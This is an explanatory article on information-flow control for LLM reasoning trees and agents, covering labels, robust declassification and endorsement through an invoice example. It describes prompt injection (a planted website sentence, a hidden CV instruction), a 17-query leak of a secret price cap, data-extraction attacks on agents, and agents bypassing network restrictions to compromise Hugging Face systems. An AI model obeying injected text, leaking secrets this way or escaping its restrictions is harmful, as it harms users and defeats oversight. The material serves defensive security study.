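# Declassification and Endorsement of Subanswers in a Reasoning Tree

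## What a reasoning tree is and why its labels must sometimes be lowered

A reasoning tree is a way of answering a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones. The original question is at the root. The person or language model working on it writes subquestions and gives each one to a separate worker. Workers may divide their subquestions again, until the questions at the leaves are small enough to answer directly. Each parent then combines the answers to its subquestions into a single answer and passes that to the node above. A worker normally sees little of the larger problem beyond its own subquestion, and the parent normally sees the worker's answer but little of the work behind it.

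Suppose a parent receives replies from two workers, one that has read a confidential file and one that has read a web page a stranger could have edited. Deciding what the parent may do with these replies is a problem of information-flow control, a field of computer security that tracks where data came from and limits where it may go. Information-flow systems attach a label to each piece of data and deliberately relax the label at certain marked points. Declassification marks data as less secret than its sources, and endorsement marks data as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it.

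### From factored cognition to subagents

Reasoning trees come from research on AI alignment. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a training scheme called Iterated Distillation and Amplification, which depends on breaking deliberation into many small tasks that a model can learn to imitate. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to learn how much thinking can be done through such tasks, and named the idea factored cognition.

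Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains a reasoning tree with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, and will probably fail. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to equally capable copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes of their own time but run so fast that their answers come back at once. If each copy can also delegate to 100 assistants, the first two levels contain up to 10,100 helpers. Ought wanted to know which tasks would remain impossible however many levels were added.

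Ought kept the contexts narrow deliberately because it wanted recordings of explicit steps taken with limited information, which a model can train on. Christiano argued that narrow messages also leave an attacker less room. Ought built an app called Mosaic for its experiments with people, and Ought (2018) described a scheduler that spread work across the top-level questions and ensured that subquestions were resolved before their parents.

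Language models can now fill every position in the tree. In current systems, one model acts as the orchestrator. It reads the user's request, plans, and sends bounded pieces of work to subagents, which are other model instances with their own contexts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that builds labels into a reasoning tree one level deep. A planner chooses the actions. When a tool returns data that would tighten the label on the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable that the planner does not read. The planner can query a quarantined model about the variable. The quarantined model has no tools and must answer in a format that the planner specifies.

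### Labelling an invoice

Take a company assistant whose root question is whether to pay a supplier's invoice of 48,200 euros. The root asks three workers. Worker A reads the supplier's website to find the bank account. Worker B reads a confidential contract to find the price cap. Worker C checks that the lines of the invoice add up to 48,200 euros.

A label has one part for confidentiality and one for integrity. In the simplest scheme, the first is either public or secret and the second is either trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues give two examples that match workers A and B almost exactly. A search of the public web returns public, untrusted data, and a search of a corporate database returns secret, trusted data. Worker C's label is less clear. By default, FIDES treats the user's own messages as public and trusted, so if the user typed in the figures, C's answer inherits that label.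 A stricter labeller would mark C's answer untrusted because the supplier wrote the invoice. The root gets the same label either way.

| Worker | Reads | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | supplier's website | public | untrusted |
| B | contract | secret | trusted |
| C | figures in the user's request | public | trusted |

Labels come with an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to". Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) defined such a relation between classes of data, which holds when information in one class may pass into the other. Data may always move to where its use is more tightly restricted, so public data may flow into a secret file. Under integrity labels, trusted data may flow to an untrusted place, because treating a reliable number as unreliable does no harm. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld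 and Zdancewic, combines the secrecy and integrity orders into a diamond. The bottom is (public, trusted), which a program may use anywhere, and the top is (secret, untrusted), the most restricted. The two mixed pairs lie between them, and neither may flow to the other.

What label does a combination deserve? Denning gives it the join of its inputs' labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label to which every input may flow. The argument is one of consistency. If the sum a + b could go somewhere that a may not, a program could set b to zero and smuggle a out as a sum. For pairs, the join takes the strictest value in each part:

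(public, untrusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, trusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The root's conclusion is therefore labeled both secret and untrusted, the top of the diamond, even though no single worker handled data that was both. Finer labels behave the same way. Costa and colleagues also allow a confidentiality label to be the set of people who may read the data and an integrity label to be the set of people who could have written it. Combining two documents then takes the intersection of their reader sets and the union of their writer sets.

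With ordinary code, an analyst can often see that a particular input never reaches a particular output. Language models blend everything in their context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now one can only assume that a model's output carries the union of its input labels. This leads to the well-known problem of label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label and the labels stop distinguishing anything. A tree delays this because worker A never sees the contract and worker B never sees the website, but the root reads both replies. Researchers have tried to identify which inputs influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. This would not help with the invoice, because the decision to pay depends on both the account and the cap.

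### Noninterference, and why nobody can live with it

Strict labelling enforces noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, says that one party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second sees afterwards. The test is to run the system, run it again with all of the first party's actions deleted from the input, and compare what the second party sees.

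Myers and colleagues state the version for programs. A command c satisfies noninterference if

∀ℓ, M₁, M₂: M₁ =ℓ M₂ ⟹ ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ℓ ⟨M₂, c⟩

Here M₁ and M₂ are two starting memories that look identical to an observer at level ℓ, and the observer must still be unable to tell the two executions apart after c has run on each. Changing the price cap in the contract must therefore change nothing public (secrecy), and changing the supplier's website must change nothing trusted (integrity).

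The invoice tree breaks both halves by design. A payment order should be a trusted action, but its destination comes from the website, and getting it was the reason for asking worker A. The supplier can also see whether the money arrives. If the company pays only when the price is within the cap, the supplier can infer from a payment that the cap is at least 48,200 euros.

The choice of steps can also leak information. Denning gives the example "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. A root that consults the supplier's website only after B has reported an acceptable price leaks in the same way, because the visit may show up in the website's analytics. Strict systems therefore also keep a control label, which records everything that influenced the choice of the current step. Costa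 and colleagues chose not to block this channel in FIDES. They argue that full noninterference would amount to forbidding any tool call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read a secret.

### Downgrade points

Costa and colleagues give two example policies for tool calls. A consequential call may proceed only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and data may leave through a channel only if everyone on that channel may read it. The invoice conclusion fails both, so the assistant can neither pay the supplier nor write back with a refusal. A bigger tree doesn't help, because joins only raise labels and a single untrusted leaf at any depth makes the root untrusted.

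A useful tree therefore needs places where someone deliberately lowers a label. Rushby draws the classical arrangement for the four American classification levels, in which information moves up freely but moves down, say from Top Secret to Confidential, only through a separate and presumably trusted Downgrader. In the invoice tree, the company might endorse worker A's account number as it arrives. The root's conclusion then becomes (secret, trusted) and passes the first policy. The company might also declassify the decision alone, pay or don't pay, so that the supplier may see it while the cap stays secret.

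In the language of Myers and colleagues, declassifying or endorsing an expression changes its label but not its value. Endorsing an account number therefore does not check it. Any good reason to trust the number, such as a match with last year's payments, has to come from elsewhere in the system. This is why the theory attaches conditions to downgrade points. One of these, robustness, requires that an untrusted party can affect neither what is downgraded nor whether it is downgraded.

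This is also why auditors concentrate on these points. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) give a formal basis for this practice in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*. In their model, an attacker can read public variables and rewrite untrusted ones throughout a program's execution. They proved that if the program passes their type checker, this attacker is no more powerful than one who can interfere only at the downgrade statements.

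Endorsement is called downgrading even though it raises trust. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) explains the term by separating two orders on the same set of labels. Both orders rise with more confidentiality, but the trust order rises with more integrity and the flow order with less. Endorsement therefore moves data up the trust order and down the flow order. The term follows the flow order because endorsed data, like declassified data, has fewer restrictions on its use. However, Myers and colleagues had earlier described the same operation as upgrading.

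### Unsteered is not the same as correct

A certificate on a worker's answer might mean that no untrusted party steered the answer, or that the answer is correct. Integrity labels track only whether an untrusted party could have steered it.

The two claims differ in logical form. As Kanniwadi and Myers explain, the standard way to specify correct behaviour is to list the permitted executions, so one can judge whether a run is allowed by examining that run alone. Information flow concerns causes, which a single run does not reveal. To find out whether the website's owner steered worker A, one has to compare what A returns now with what it would have returned if the page's text had been different.

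Kanniwadi and Myers also show that a program can satisfy their security condition and still be useless. They take an insecure sealed-bid auction, in which a bidder can exploit a rival's hidden bid, and change the program so that it always returns 0. The changed program satisfies the condition because no bidder can affect a constant, but it no longer works as an auction. Similarly, if worker C replied "the sum is right" to every invoice, no one could steer it, but it would not be checking anything.

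An untrusted answer can also be correct. The account number on a supplier's website is usually right, but worker A's answer is untrusted because whoever edits the page could change it. Digital signatures do not guarantee correctness, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, authentication establishes only where something came from. A signed invoice proves that the supplier sent it, but the supplier may have added it up wrongly.

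Wrong answers also have different causes. Worker A might return a criminal's account number because someone planted a sentence on the website telling AI readers that the bank details have changed. A's label marks the risk of this kind of attack, which is called prompt injection. Worker C reads nothing hostile but can still get the sum wrong. Costa and colleagues note that language models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

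A model can also misbehave without anyone prompting it to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some safeguards disabled, bypassed their network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. An integrity label that records outside influence can't identify such a worker, but confidentiality rules, if fully enforced, still limit where the worker can send what it has read.

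How much an integrity label guarantees therefore depends on whether the model itself counts as an input. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, so a worker's answer inherits only the labels of what the worker read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted regardless of what it has read. If we apply this assumption to a reasoning tree, the join must include the model's label as well as the data's. Worker C's sum is then untrusted even if no worker has opened a web page, and every answer a model gives needs an endorsement before the company can act on it.

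## Declassification: releasing an answer drawn from confidential material

Worker B has read the contract, so its answers can depend on the price cap. The company wants to tell the supplier only whether the invoice is within the cap. Any such message breaks noninterference, so the company needs another test of whether the release is safe.

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a test called robust declassification for systems modelled as states and transitions. The test compares a passive attacker, who only watches public outputs, with an active attacker, who also changes untrusted data or code. A declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to programs in 2006. They point out that an auditor of a robust system only has to check that the releases are as intended when the attacker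 does nothing, without reasoning about every possible attack.

### Programs with holes

Myers and colleagues write the trusted code as a program c with holes, marked [•], which the attacker fills with their own code. In the invoice tree, the trusted code is the company's orchestration, and a hole is any step the supplier can steer, such as worker A's reading of the website. The code in a hole may read and write only variables that are both public and untrusted, and it may not declassify anything. The attacker therefore can't print the secret directly and has to make the trusted code release it.

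The program c is robust if

∀M₁, M₂, a, a′: ⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩ ⟹ ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩

M₁ and M₂ are starting memories with different secrets, such as two versions of the contract with different caps, and a and a′ are two ways of filling the holes. The symbol ≅ means that both runs finish and look the same to the attacker, while ≈ means that they look the same if both finish. So if an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart using a, switching to a′ must not help.

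The left side requires both runs to finish because an incompetent attacker could insert an endless loop and see less than someone who only watches. Every pair of secrets would look alike under that attack, so without this requirement the definition would forbid even the intended releases. The definition ignores timing, so if B took longer over prices close to the cap, the program would still count as robust even though the supplier could learn something from the delay.

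Two of the paper's short programs differ only in how far the attacker can reach. Both have this form:

```
[•]; if x then y := declassify(z) else skip
```

Here z is secret and trusted, and y is public. In the robust program, x is public and trusted. The program violates noninterference because it releases z whenever x is true. But code in the hole can't change x or z, so every attack leads to the same release.

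In the non-robust program, x is untrusted. If two memories differ only in z, an attacker who sets x to 0 sees the same outputs from both, but an attacker who sets x to 1 sees z and can tell the memories apart. The left side of the definition therefore holds for this pair, and the right side fails.

The definition compares every attack with every other because nobody knows in advance how the untrusted code will behave. Myers and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sets an untrusted variable x to 1, runs the attacker's code, loops while x is positive, and then releases a secret if x is 0. If the attacker does nothing, the program loops forever, so comparing attacks only with inactivity would miss the leak. The leak appears when an attack that sets x to −1, which ends the loop without releasing the secret, is compared with one that sets x to 0, which releases it.

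### What the compiler checks

Since nobody can try every attack, Myers and colleagues give a typing rule that a compiler can apply to each declassification:

```
Γ ⊢ e : ℓ′     ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(v)     I(ℓ) = I(ℓ′)     pc, ℓ′ ∈ H_I
----------------------------------------------------------------
                Γ, pc ⊢ v := declassify(e, ℓ)
```

The conditions above the line must hold before the program may run the statement below it. Γ lists the label of each variable, e is the expression to release, ℓ′ is its current label, ℓ is its new label, and pc is the control label. The variable v that receives the result must be at least as restricted as the new label joined with the control label. The condition I(ℓ) = I(ℓ′) lets declassification lower secrecy but not change integrity. The last condition stops attackers by requiring both the control label and the label of the released data to belong to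 H_I, the set of trusted labels. Myers and colleagues proved that every program that passes these checks is robust.

A trusted control label prevents an attacker from deciding whether a release happens, and trusted data prevents an attacker from deciding what the program releases. An earlier type system by Zdancewic required only the trusted control label, and Myers and colleagues found an insecure program that it wrongly accepts. An untrusted variable selects one of two secrets, the program copies that secret into y, and a later line that always runs releases y. The control label on that line is trusted, but the attacker has picked the secret. A reasoning tree would have the same flaw if a supplier's email could influence B's choice of which contract clause to copy into its answer, and the company then released every answer from B.

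Attacker code may run in a hole only where the control label is public, because otherwise the attacker learns a secret from the fact that the code ran. The root that visits the supplier's website only after B has approved the price breaks this rule.

### Finding the cap in 17 questions

Suppose worker B tests whether amount ≤ cap, and the company declassifies the result. If the company chose the amount, the amount is public, the cap is secret, and both are trusted, so the result is (secret, trusted). If the control label is also trusted, the release passes the rule. The supplier learns that the cap is at least 48,200 euros, which the company has decided to accept.

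Now suppose the supplier chooses the amount. It emails one revised quote after another, and the assistant automatically answers each with "within the cap" or "over the cap". Say the cap is 52,750 euros, and the supplier knows only that it is a whole number of euros up to 100,000. The assistant answers that 50,000 is within the cap and that 75,000 and 62,500 are over it. After these three quotes the supplier knows that the cap is between 50,000 and 62,499, and each further quote can halve the remaining range. Sixteen answers have only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations, too few to distinguish every possible cap, but 17 have 131,072, so the supplier can always find the cap with 17 quotes.

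The broken premise is the one about the released data:

(public, untrusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The label ℓ′ of the comparison is no longer in H_I, so the compiler rejects the program before the supplier has asked anything. The control label is untrusted too, because the supplier decides when to send a quote. Fixing the control label alone would not help, because a company that ran exactly 17 tests on its own schedule would still reveal the cap if the supplier picked the amounts.

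A single question can violate the definition. A quote of 48,200 gets a yes whether the cap is 52,750 or 70,000, so the supplier cannot tell the two caps apart. But a quote of 60,000 gets a no under the lower cap and a yes under the higher one, so the supplier can distinguish them.

Myers and colleagues call this kind of misuse laundering. Their main example is a password checker, which has to declassify whether a login attempt matched. An attacker replaces the stored password with another secret and submits a guess, and the checker reports whether the two are equal. If the secret is known to be 2 or 3, a guess of 2 reveals which it is, whereas a guess of 0 reveals nothing. The typing rule rejects this program because the guess is untrusted. Worker B leaks faster than a password checker, because a failed password guess eliminates only one value. With equality tests, the supplier might need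 99,999 guesses to find the cap.

The protection depends on accurate labels. FIDES treats the user's own messages as trusted by default. If an employee copies the amount from the supplier's email into a request, the amount is therefore labeled trusted, although the supplier chose it. The 17-question attack then passes the typing rule without the employee realizing it. If the amount keeps its untrusted label, even a single legitimate invoice fails the rule. Myers and colleagues handle such cases with qualified robustness, a weaker guarantee under which the program first endorses the outsider's choice.

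### What, who, where and when

A robust program can still release far too much. If the company publishes the entire contract on its own initiative, no outsider has influenced the release, so it satisfies the definition of robustness. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* sorts release policies by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. The company could base a rule for the invoice on any of these.

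| Question | A possible rule for the invoice |
|---|---|
| What? | only whether 48,200 euros is within the cap |
| Who? | no outsider may influence the amount or the decision to test it |
| Where? | only at worker B's comparison |
| When? | only after the company has placed the order |

Sabelfeld and Sands place robustness under the question of who controls a release, because it concerns whether active attackers can manipulate the release. They note that without active attackers every declassification is trivially robust. Myers and colleagues agree, but add that their type system also controls where releases occur, by allowing them only at marked statements. They also distinguish robustness from access control. An access rule can stop the supplier from declassifying the cap directly, while robustness also stops the supplier from influencing someone else's declassification.

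Sabelfeld and Sands give an example very close to the invoice. A shop's policy allows it to log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. This limits what the shop releases but doesn't restrict who picks the digits. An attacker who asks for different digits at each purchase collects the whole number, even though every release complies with the policy.

An equivalence relation can specify exactly what information a system may release. It groups together secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. To release only whether a number is odd or even, the system puts all even numbers in one group and all odd numbers in another, and must give the same public output for any two numbers in the same group. Noninterference is the strictest case, with all secrets in one group. In the invoice example, the two groups are caps of at least 48,200 euros and caps below that amount.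 Each new amount the supplier tests can split one of the groups in two, and after 17 well-chosen amounts the real cap is alone in its group.

These relations measure what someone could work out in principle, however hard the calculation. Under delimited release, a policy of this type, the programmer lists the expressions that a program may reveal. If the list includes a hash of a secret and no two secrets share a hash, then printing the secret itself also satisfies the definition. This is awkward, but not unreasonable for a price cap, since anyone who knows the hash function can hash all 100,000 candidates and look for the match.

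Rushby's downgrader addresses the "where" question. It makes information take an approved route but doesn't control who directs it there. Myers and colleagues note that a typical model built on this idea would accept the password-laundering program as secure. A "when" condition could, for example, require a paid information service to withhold its product until the buyer's payment arrives.

### Asking a model whether an answer gives anything away

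Label explosion in AI agents often leaves a harmless message marked secret. The declassifier's job is mostly to recognise that such a message contains nothing confidential and let it through. This differs from worker B's job because the declassifier is not supposed to release a chosen fact.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind called FlowSeal. It assumes that an outsider talks to someone's personal agent and tries to extract private records. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows writes to recipients the owner trusts and blocks writes to blacklisted ones. If the recipient is unknown and the agent might be carrying protected records, the code calls a separate model as a checker. The checker receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and must return one word,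 SAFE or BLOCKED. It should block anything that reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases a record. Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE.

One of their attacks closely resembles the search for the cap. The attacker makes a shared page that mixes genuine and invented facts about a person, then asks the agent to tidy it by deleting whatever doesn't match its records. The agent writes nothing private, but it leaves only the true entries on the page, so the attacker learns which facts are genuine. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence was detailed consent instructions in the agent's prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal.

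Two other attacks had similar results. Asking the agent to fill in its part of a collaborative document exposed 52.2% of items under the prompt defence and 0.5% under FlowSeal. Splitting the request and the disclosure between email and a shared page exposed 43.8% under the prompt defence and 2.2% under FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, and FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of items across all eight attacks. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful prompt-based defence.

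Most of this usefulness depends on the checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always blocks, leakage in the collaborative-document attack was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allows, the agent completed 79.4% of the harmless tasks, but leakage rose to 24.9%. The interceptor guarantees a check, but the decision is still a model's judgement.

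FlowSeal is much worse at releasing what it should. Its checker would block worker B's "within the cap" because the answer derives from the contract, and B would have to ask the owner for consent. Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests of this sort, with owners instructed to say yes. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the authorised items, while the four prompt-based defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. The agent often didn't ask for consent.

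Releasing an output because the checker approved it fails both premises of the robustness rule. The data is untrusted because the agent wrote the proposed output after a conversation with the attacker, and the agent wrote it because the attacker asked. Keeping the conversation from the checker helps because the attacker can't argue with the checker directly, but the attacker can still influence the text it inspects. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model.

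The design is partly defensible. If the checker never makes a mistake, everything it passes is free of protected information, no secret is declassified, and robustness holds for the content of the messages. The guarantee is therefore about as good as the checker's accuracy. Shim and colleagues report that it mainly misses paraphrases and values buried in longer sentences. They also suggest an attacker could split one fact across several writes that each look harmless.

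Even a perfect checker's verdict depends on the secret records, so an outsider who can see which writes succeed may learn something about them. If an attacker gets the agent to post a series of guesses about the cap and the checker blocks only the correct one, the attacker can work out the cap from which guess is missing. Limiting the checker's output to a single word keeps its explanation from leaking, but doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

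A checker might do better if it knew which parts of the context had shaped the output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by slightly disturbing the vectors that represent a span of the input inside the model and measuring how much the probabilities of the next output token change. If they barely change, little information flows from that span to the output.

Formally, the flow is the mutual information I(U; Y) between a random disturbance U of size τ and the next token Y, meaning how much the token reveals about the disturbance. This is too expensive to compute, so the method uses a substitute:

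GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM)

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, and M is a matrix that measures how strongly each direction of disturbance moves the model's output. Štorek and colleagues proved in the proof checker Lean that I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ approaches zero. The error term o(τ) shrinks faster than the disturbance. The result assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt.

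In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows it, and the method attributes 82 bits of information flow to the injected text, compared with 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria.

The flow score alone is not enough to decide whether to allow an action, because private data may have good reason to appear in an output. Štorek and colleagues therefore show a model the one, two or three most influential spans, along with the user's task and the proposed action, and the model answers allow or deny. With this reduced evidence, detection performance was 0.97 to 1.22 times that of the same model reading the agent's full record. Showing the single most influential span used 27–37% of the tokens on two prompt injection benchmarks. On AgentDAM, a benchmark of privacy leaks, the method used 76–81%.

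The raw flow scores were weakest on AgentDAM, the benchmark that matters most for declassification. Štorek and colleagues measured how well the scores separate runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the 50 most influential tokens and averaging over six models, they found values of 0.91 and 0.92 on the injection benchmarks and 0.75 on AgentDAM.

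I(U; Y) also doesn't measure what the supplier learns. Suppose the cap is 90,000 euros and B answers yes to 48,200. Slightly disturbing the representation of "90,000" might leave that yes unchanged, so the estimated flow could be close to zero, but the supplier has still learned that the cap is at least 48,200. The GIF bound covers only small changes around the actual prompt, while robustness and the equivalence relations compare the real cap with every other possible cap.

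GIF could supply evidence for the robustness rule, since it can trace untrusted text as well as private text. A test of a release should check whether private data reaches the output and whether untrusted text influenced the same output. Štorek and colleagues evaluate these as separate tasks. For privacy leaks, their declassifier judges whether the private spans belong in the output, so it could miss a supplier's choice of amount. They leave a formal account of the declassifier's guarantees to future work.

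### Releasing one exact message

A person can make the decision instead of the model. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer that carries out an agent's actions, in which a person can approve one specific confidential message. Each approval covers the exact content, the recipient, the versions and labels of the source documents, and a deadline. The agent can use the approval only once and can't pass it on. Immediately before sending the message, the runtime checks that the approved details still hold. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the runtime treats the approval as used and does not send the message again.

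The approval does not change any labels. The contract stays secret after B's "within the cap" is released, and the next message needs its own check. Messages between a parent process and its children also keep their labels, so a worker can't remove a secret's label by passing the secret to another worker. A learned classifier may flag concerns or send a request to a human, but Zhang does not accept its findings in place of a missing permission.

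These conditions stop several attacks that happen after approval. An attacker who controls the model's output can't replace "yes" with the cap, redirect the message or reuse the approval. But robustness also covers what happened before the person saw the request. In the 17-question attack, every message is exactly what it appears to be, so binding each approval to its content doesn't stop a busy employee from releasing the cap by approving 17 accurate answers. Because each approval records the version of the contract behind it, the company could at least count the answers it has released from the same contract and stop after the first.

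Agent libOS does have a mechanism that comes close to the typing rule. In simplified form, the runtime allows a message to leave only if

(the recipient is cleared for the data, or a valid approval exists) and (the data meets the minimum integrity for the operation)

If the company requires trusted data for every message that draws on the contract, the runtime blocks an answer computed from an amount the supplier chose. This enforces the premise about released data. It should also catch many failures of the control premise, because the runtime never drops a label just because the model seems to have ignored some of its context. A supplier's email that prompted the release would therefore lower the integrity of the reply. But the trusted-data requirement is optional, and without it a person can approve the release of an answer that an outsider steered.

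Zhang reports that all 33 tasks in the main evaluation passed both the success and safety checks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases for each. The tasks test the whole runtime, including files, shell commands, memory and version control, so the results are weak evidence about confidential releases.

If the minimum integrity is set high, the honest invoice also fails because the supplier wrote its figures. Human approval of a release cannot waive the integrity requirement. Someone must first raise the integrity of the amount, and in Agent libOS only processes with a separate administrative permission can do that.

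## Endorsement: the conditions for treating an untrusted answer as trusted

Under the robustness rule, the company can't answer even an honest supplier, because the supplier wrote the amount that worker B compares with the cap. Passing the amount through another worker doesn't make it trusted. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one query to the next, a quarantined model's summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted. Any system that answers outsiders has this problem, because their untrusted requests influence what it releases.

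Myers and colleagues illustrate endorsement with a seller of information. A customer chooses between two confidential items, and the seller doesn't care which one as long as the customer pays. The program violates robustness because the customer's choice determines which secret is released. They fix this by endorsing the choice before using it, which declares that "the real security policy is insensitive to the value". Similarly, the company can endorse the figure of 48,200 euros, compare it with the cap, and declassify the answer.

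### Qualified robustness

The customer's choice still changes what the seller releases, so endorsement needs a weaker definition of security. Myers and colleagues kept the formula for robustness and changed how the program runs when one applies it. An endorsement returns an arbitrary value instead of the one the attacker supplied:

⟨M, endorse(e, ℓ)⟩ → val, for any value val

One starting memory can now lead to many runs. Two memories count as indistinguishable if every finished run from one has a matching run from the other. Under this condition, called qualified robustness, changing the customer's choice in the information seller example no longer counts as an attack, because both items are possible outcomes whatever the customer does.

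The typing rule lets a program raise a value's integrity only where the control label is trusted, because otherwise an attacker could decide whether an endorsement happens. The rule does not change the value's confidentiality. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for agents that has the same safeguard. If untrusted data causes the program to reach an endorsement, the value stays untrusted.

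Myers and colleagues also apply the rule to the game of Battleship. The opponent picks a square, and the program endorses the move and then declassifies what the move reveals. The opponent may influence the release only by picking a square. But the rule does not limit the number of moves. If the company endorses and answers every quote, the program satisfies qualified robustness, and the supplier still finds the price cap in 17 quotes.

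The definition also accepts some programs it should reject, as Myers and colleagues pointed out. One of their examples takes a number from the attacker, reduces it to 0 or 1, endorses the result, and releases a secret if the result is greater than 42, which can never happen. A later line does leak the secret if the attacker has set a flag. But the definition treats the endorsed number as if it could be 43, so the secret appears to be released under every attack, the flag seems to make no difference, and the program counts as secure. The type checker does reject the program, because the flag is untrusted.

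In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) called the arbitrary values somewhat ad hoc. These values mimic what an attacker might do without describing how much control the attacker gains over secrets. The resulting guarantee concerns which runs are possible, and such guarantees can weaken when someone makes an abstract program more specific. They also objected that the earlier definitions automatically approve any program that never finishes, even if it leaks while running. This objection applies to servers and to an assistant that answers suppliers all day, since both are meant to run indefinitely.

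### Attacker control and attacker impact

Askarov and Myers start from what the attacker knows, which they represent as the set of starting memories that fit everything the attacker has seen:

k(c, m_P, e) = {m′ : m′_P = m_P, and c started in m′ can produce e}

Here c is the program, m_P is the public part of the starting memory, and e is the sequence of public events so far. The attacker knows more when the set is smaller. When the company says that 48,200 is within the cap, the supplier's set shrinks to the memories with caps of at least 48,200. An event that shrinks the set is a release event.

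Attacker control is the set of attacks that have a similar effect on this knowledge. The larger the set, the less influence the attacker has. If the real cap is 52,750, every quote up to 52,750 gets the same reply, "within the cap", so all of those quotes belong to the set. Quotes above 52,750 also get a reply, but a different one. A program is robust only if every attack that leads to a release leads to the same release, so this program is not robust.

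To allow for endorsement, Askarov and Myers leave some attacks out of the comparison:

R▷ \ Φ ⊆ R

R▷ is the set of attacks that match the actual attack so far and go on to reach a release or the end of the program. R is the set of attacks that still match after the release, and Φ is the set of attacks that would have produced a different endorsed value. If the company endorses the quote of 48,200, Φ contains every attack that would have produced a different quote, and the program satisfies the definition. The definition doesn't require arbitrary values, and it also works for programs that never finish.

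Under this definition, an endorsement covers only the value endorsed, not the untrusted data used to compute it. Askarov and Myers reject a program that endorses the result of comparing an untrusted number with one secret and then releases the result of comparing the same number with another secret. By the same reasoning, endorsing B's verdict on one contract would not allow the company to release a verdict on a second contract for the same amount, but endorsing the amount itself would cover both.

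Attacker impact, the corresponding measure for integrity, is the set of attacks that leave the same trace on trusted data. Again, a smaller set means a more powerful attacker. If the company copies whatever account number worker A finds into a payment order, each number on the website produces a different order, so the supplier has great power over the payment. If the website could only select one of two accounts already on file, many different pages would lead to the same order, and the supplier would have much less power.

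### Test first, then endorse

The forms of endorsement described so far don't test the value. Askarov and Myers observe that real programs usually do. For example, a database accepts a user's text after a filter has cleaned it, and a site accepts a new password from someone who knows the old one. They therefore formalised checked endorsement, in which the program runs a test and treats the value as trusted only on the branch where the test succeeded. An earlier web framework called Swift had introduced the idea informally.

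Their main example is a service that must keep new data secret until an embargo ends:

```
if claimed_time >= embargo_time
then return declassify(new_data)
else return old_data
```

The requester supplies the claimed time. If the embargo ends at noon, someone who asks at 9:00 and claims that it is 12:01 gets the data three hours early. The repaired program first checks that the claimed time is not in the future:

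```
endorse(claimed_time) if claimed_time <= now
then if claimed_time >= embargo_time
     then return declassify(new_data)
     else return old_data
else return old_data
```

At 9:00, the claim of 12:01 now fails the check, and the requester gets the old data. A claim of 8:00 passes, but it is before the embargo ends, so it also returns the old data. At 13:00, the requester can claim 12:30 and get the new data, or claim 8:00 and get the old data. The requester still influences the release, but can't get the new data before noon.

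The test may depend only on trusted data and on the values it is about to endorse. Askarov and Myers reject a program that endorses u if u equals u′, because the attacker can set both. For the same reason, the company shouldn't accept an account number on a website just because it matches the number in an email, if one attacker could have written both.

A test can also justify endorsing a value it doesn't examine. In a program for changing a password, the user enters a guess at the old password and a new one. The program compares only the guess with the stored password, but if they match, it endorses both the guess and the new password. The match shows that the user is entitled to choose a new password, and any choice is then acceptable.

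### Endorse only what the provider could have read

None of these rules restricts the secrecy of the endorsed data. Cecchetti and colleagues found that this omission lets an attacker log in without knowing the password. Their password checker receives a guess labeled secret and untrusted, endorses it, compares it with the stored password, and declassifies the result. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can pass the stored password itself as the guess, because the rules allow secret data to flow into a secret variable. The two values then match, so the login succeeds.

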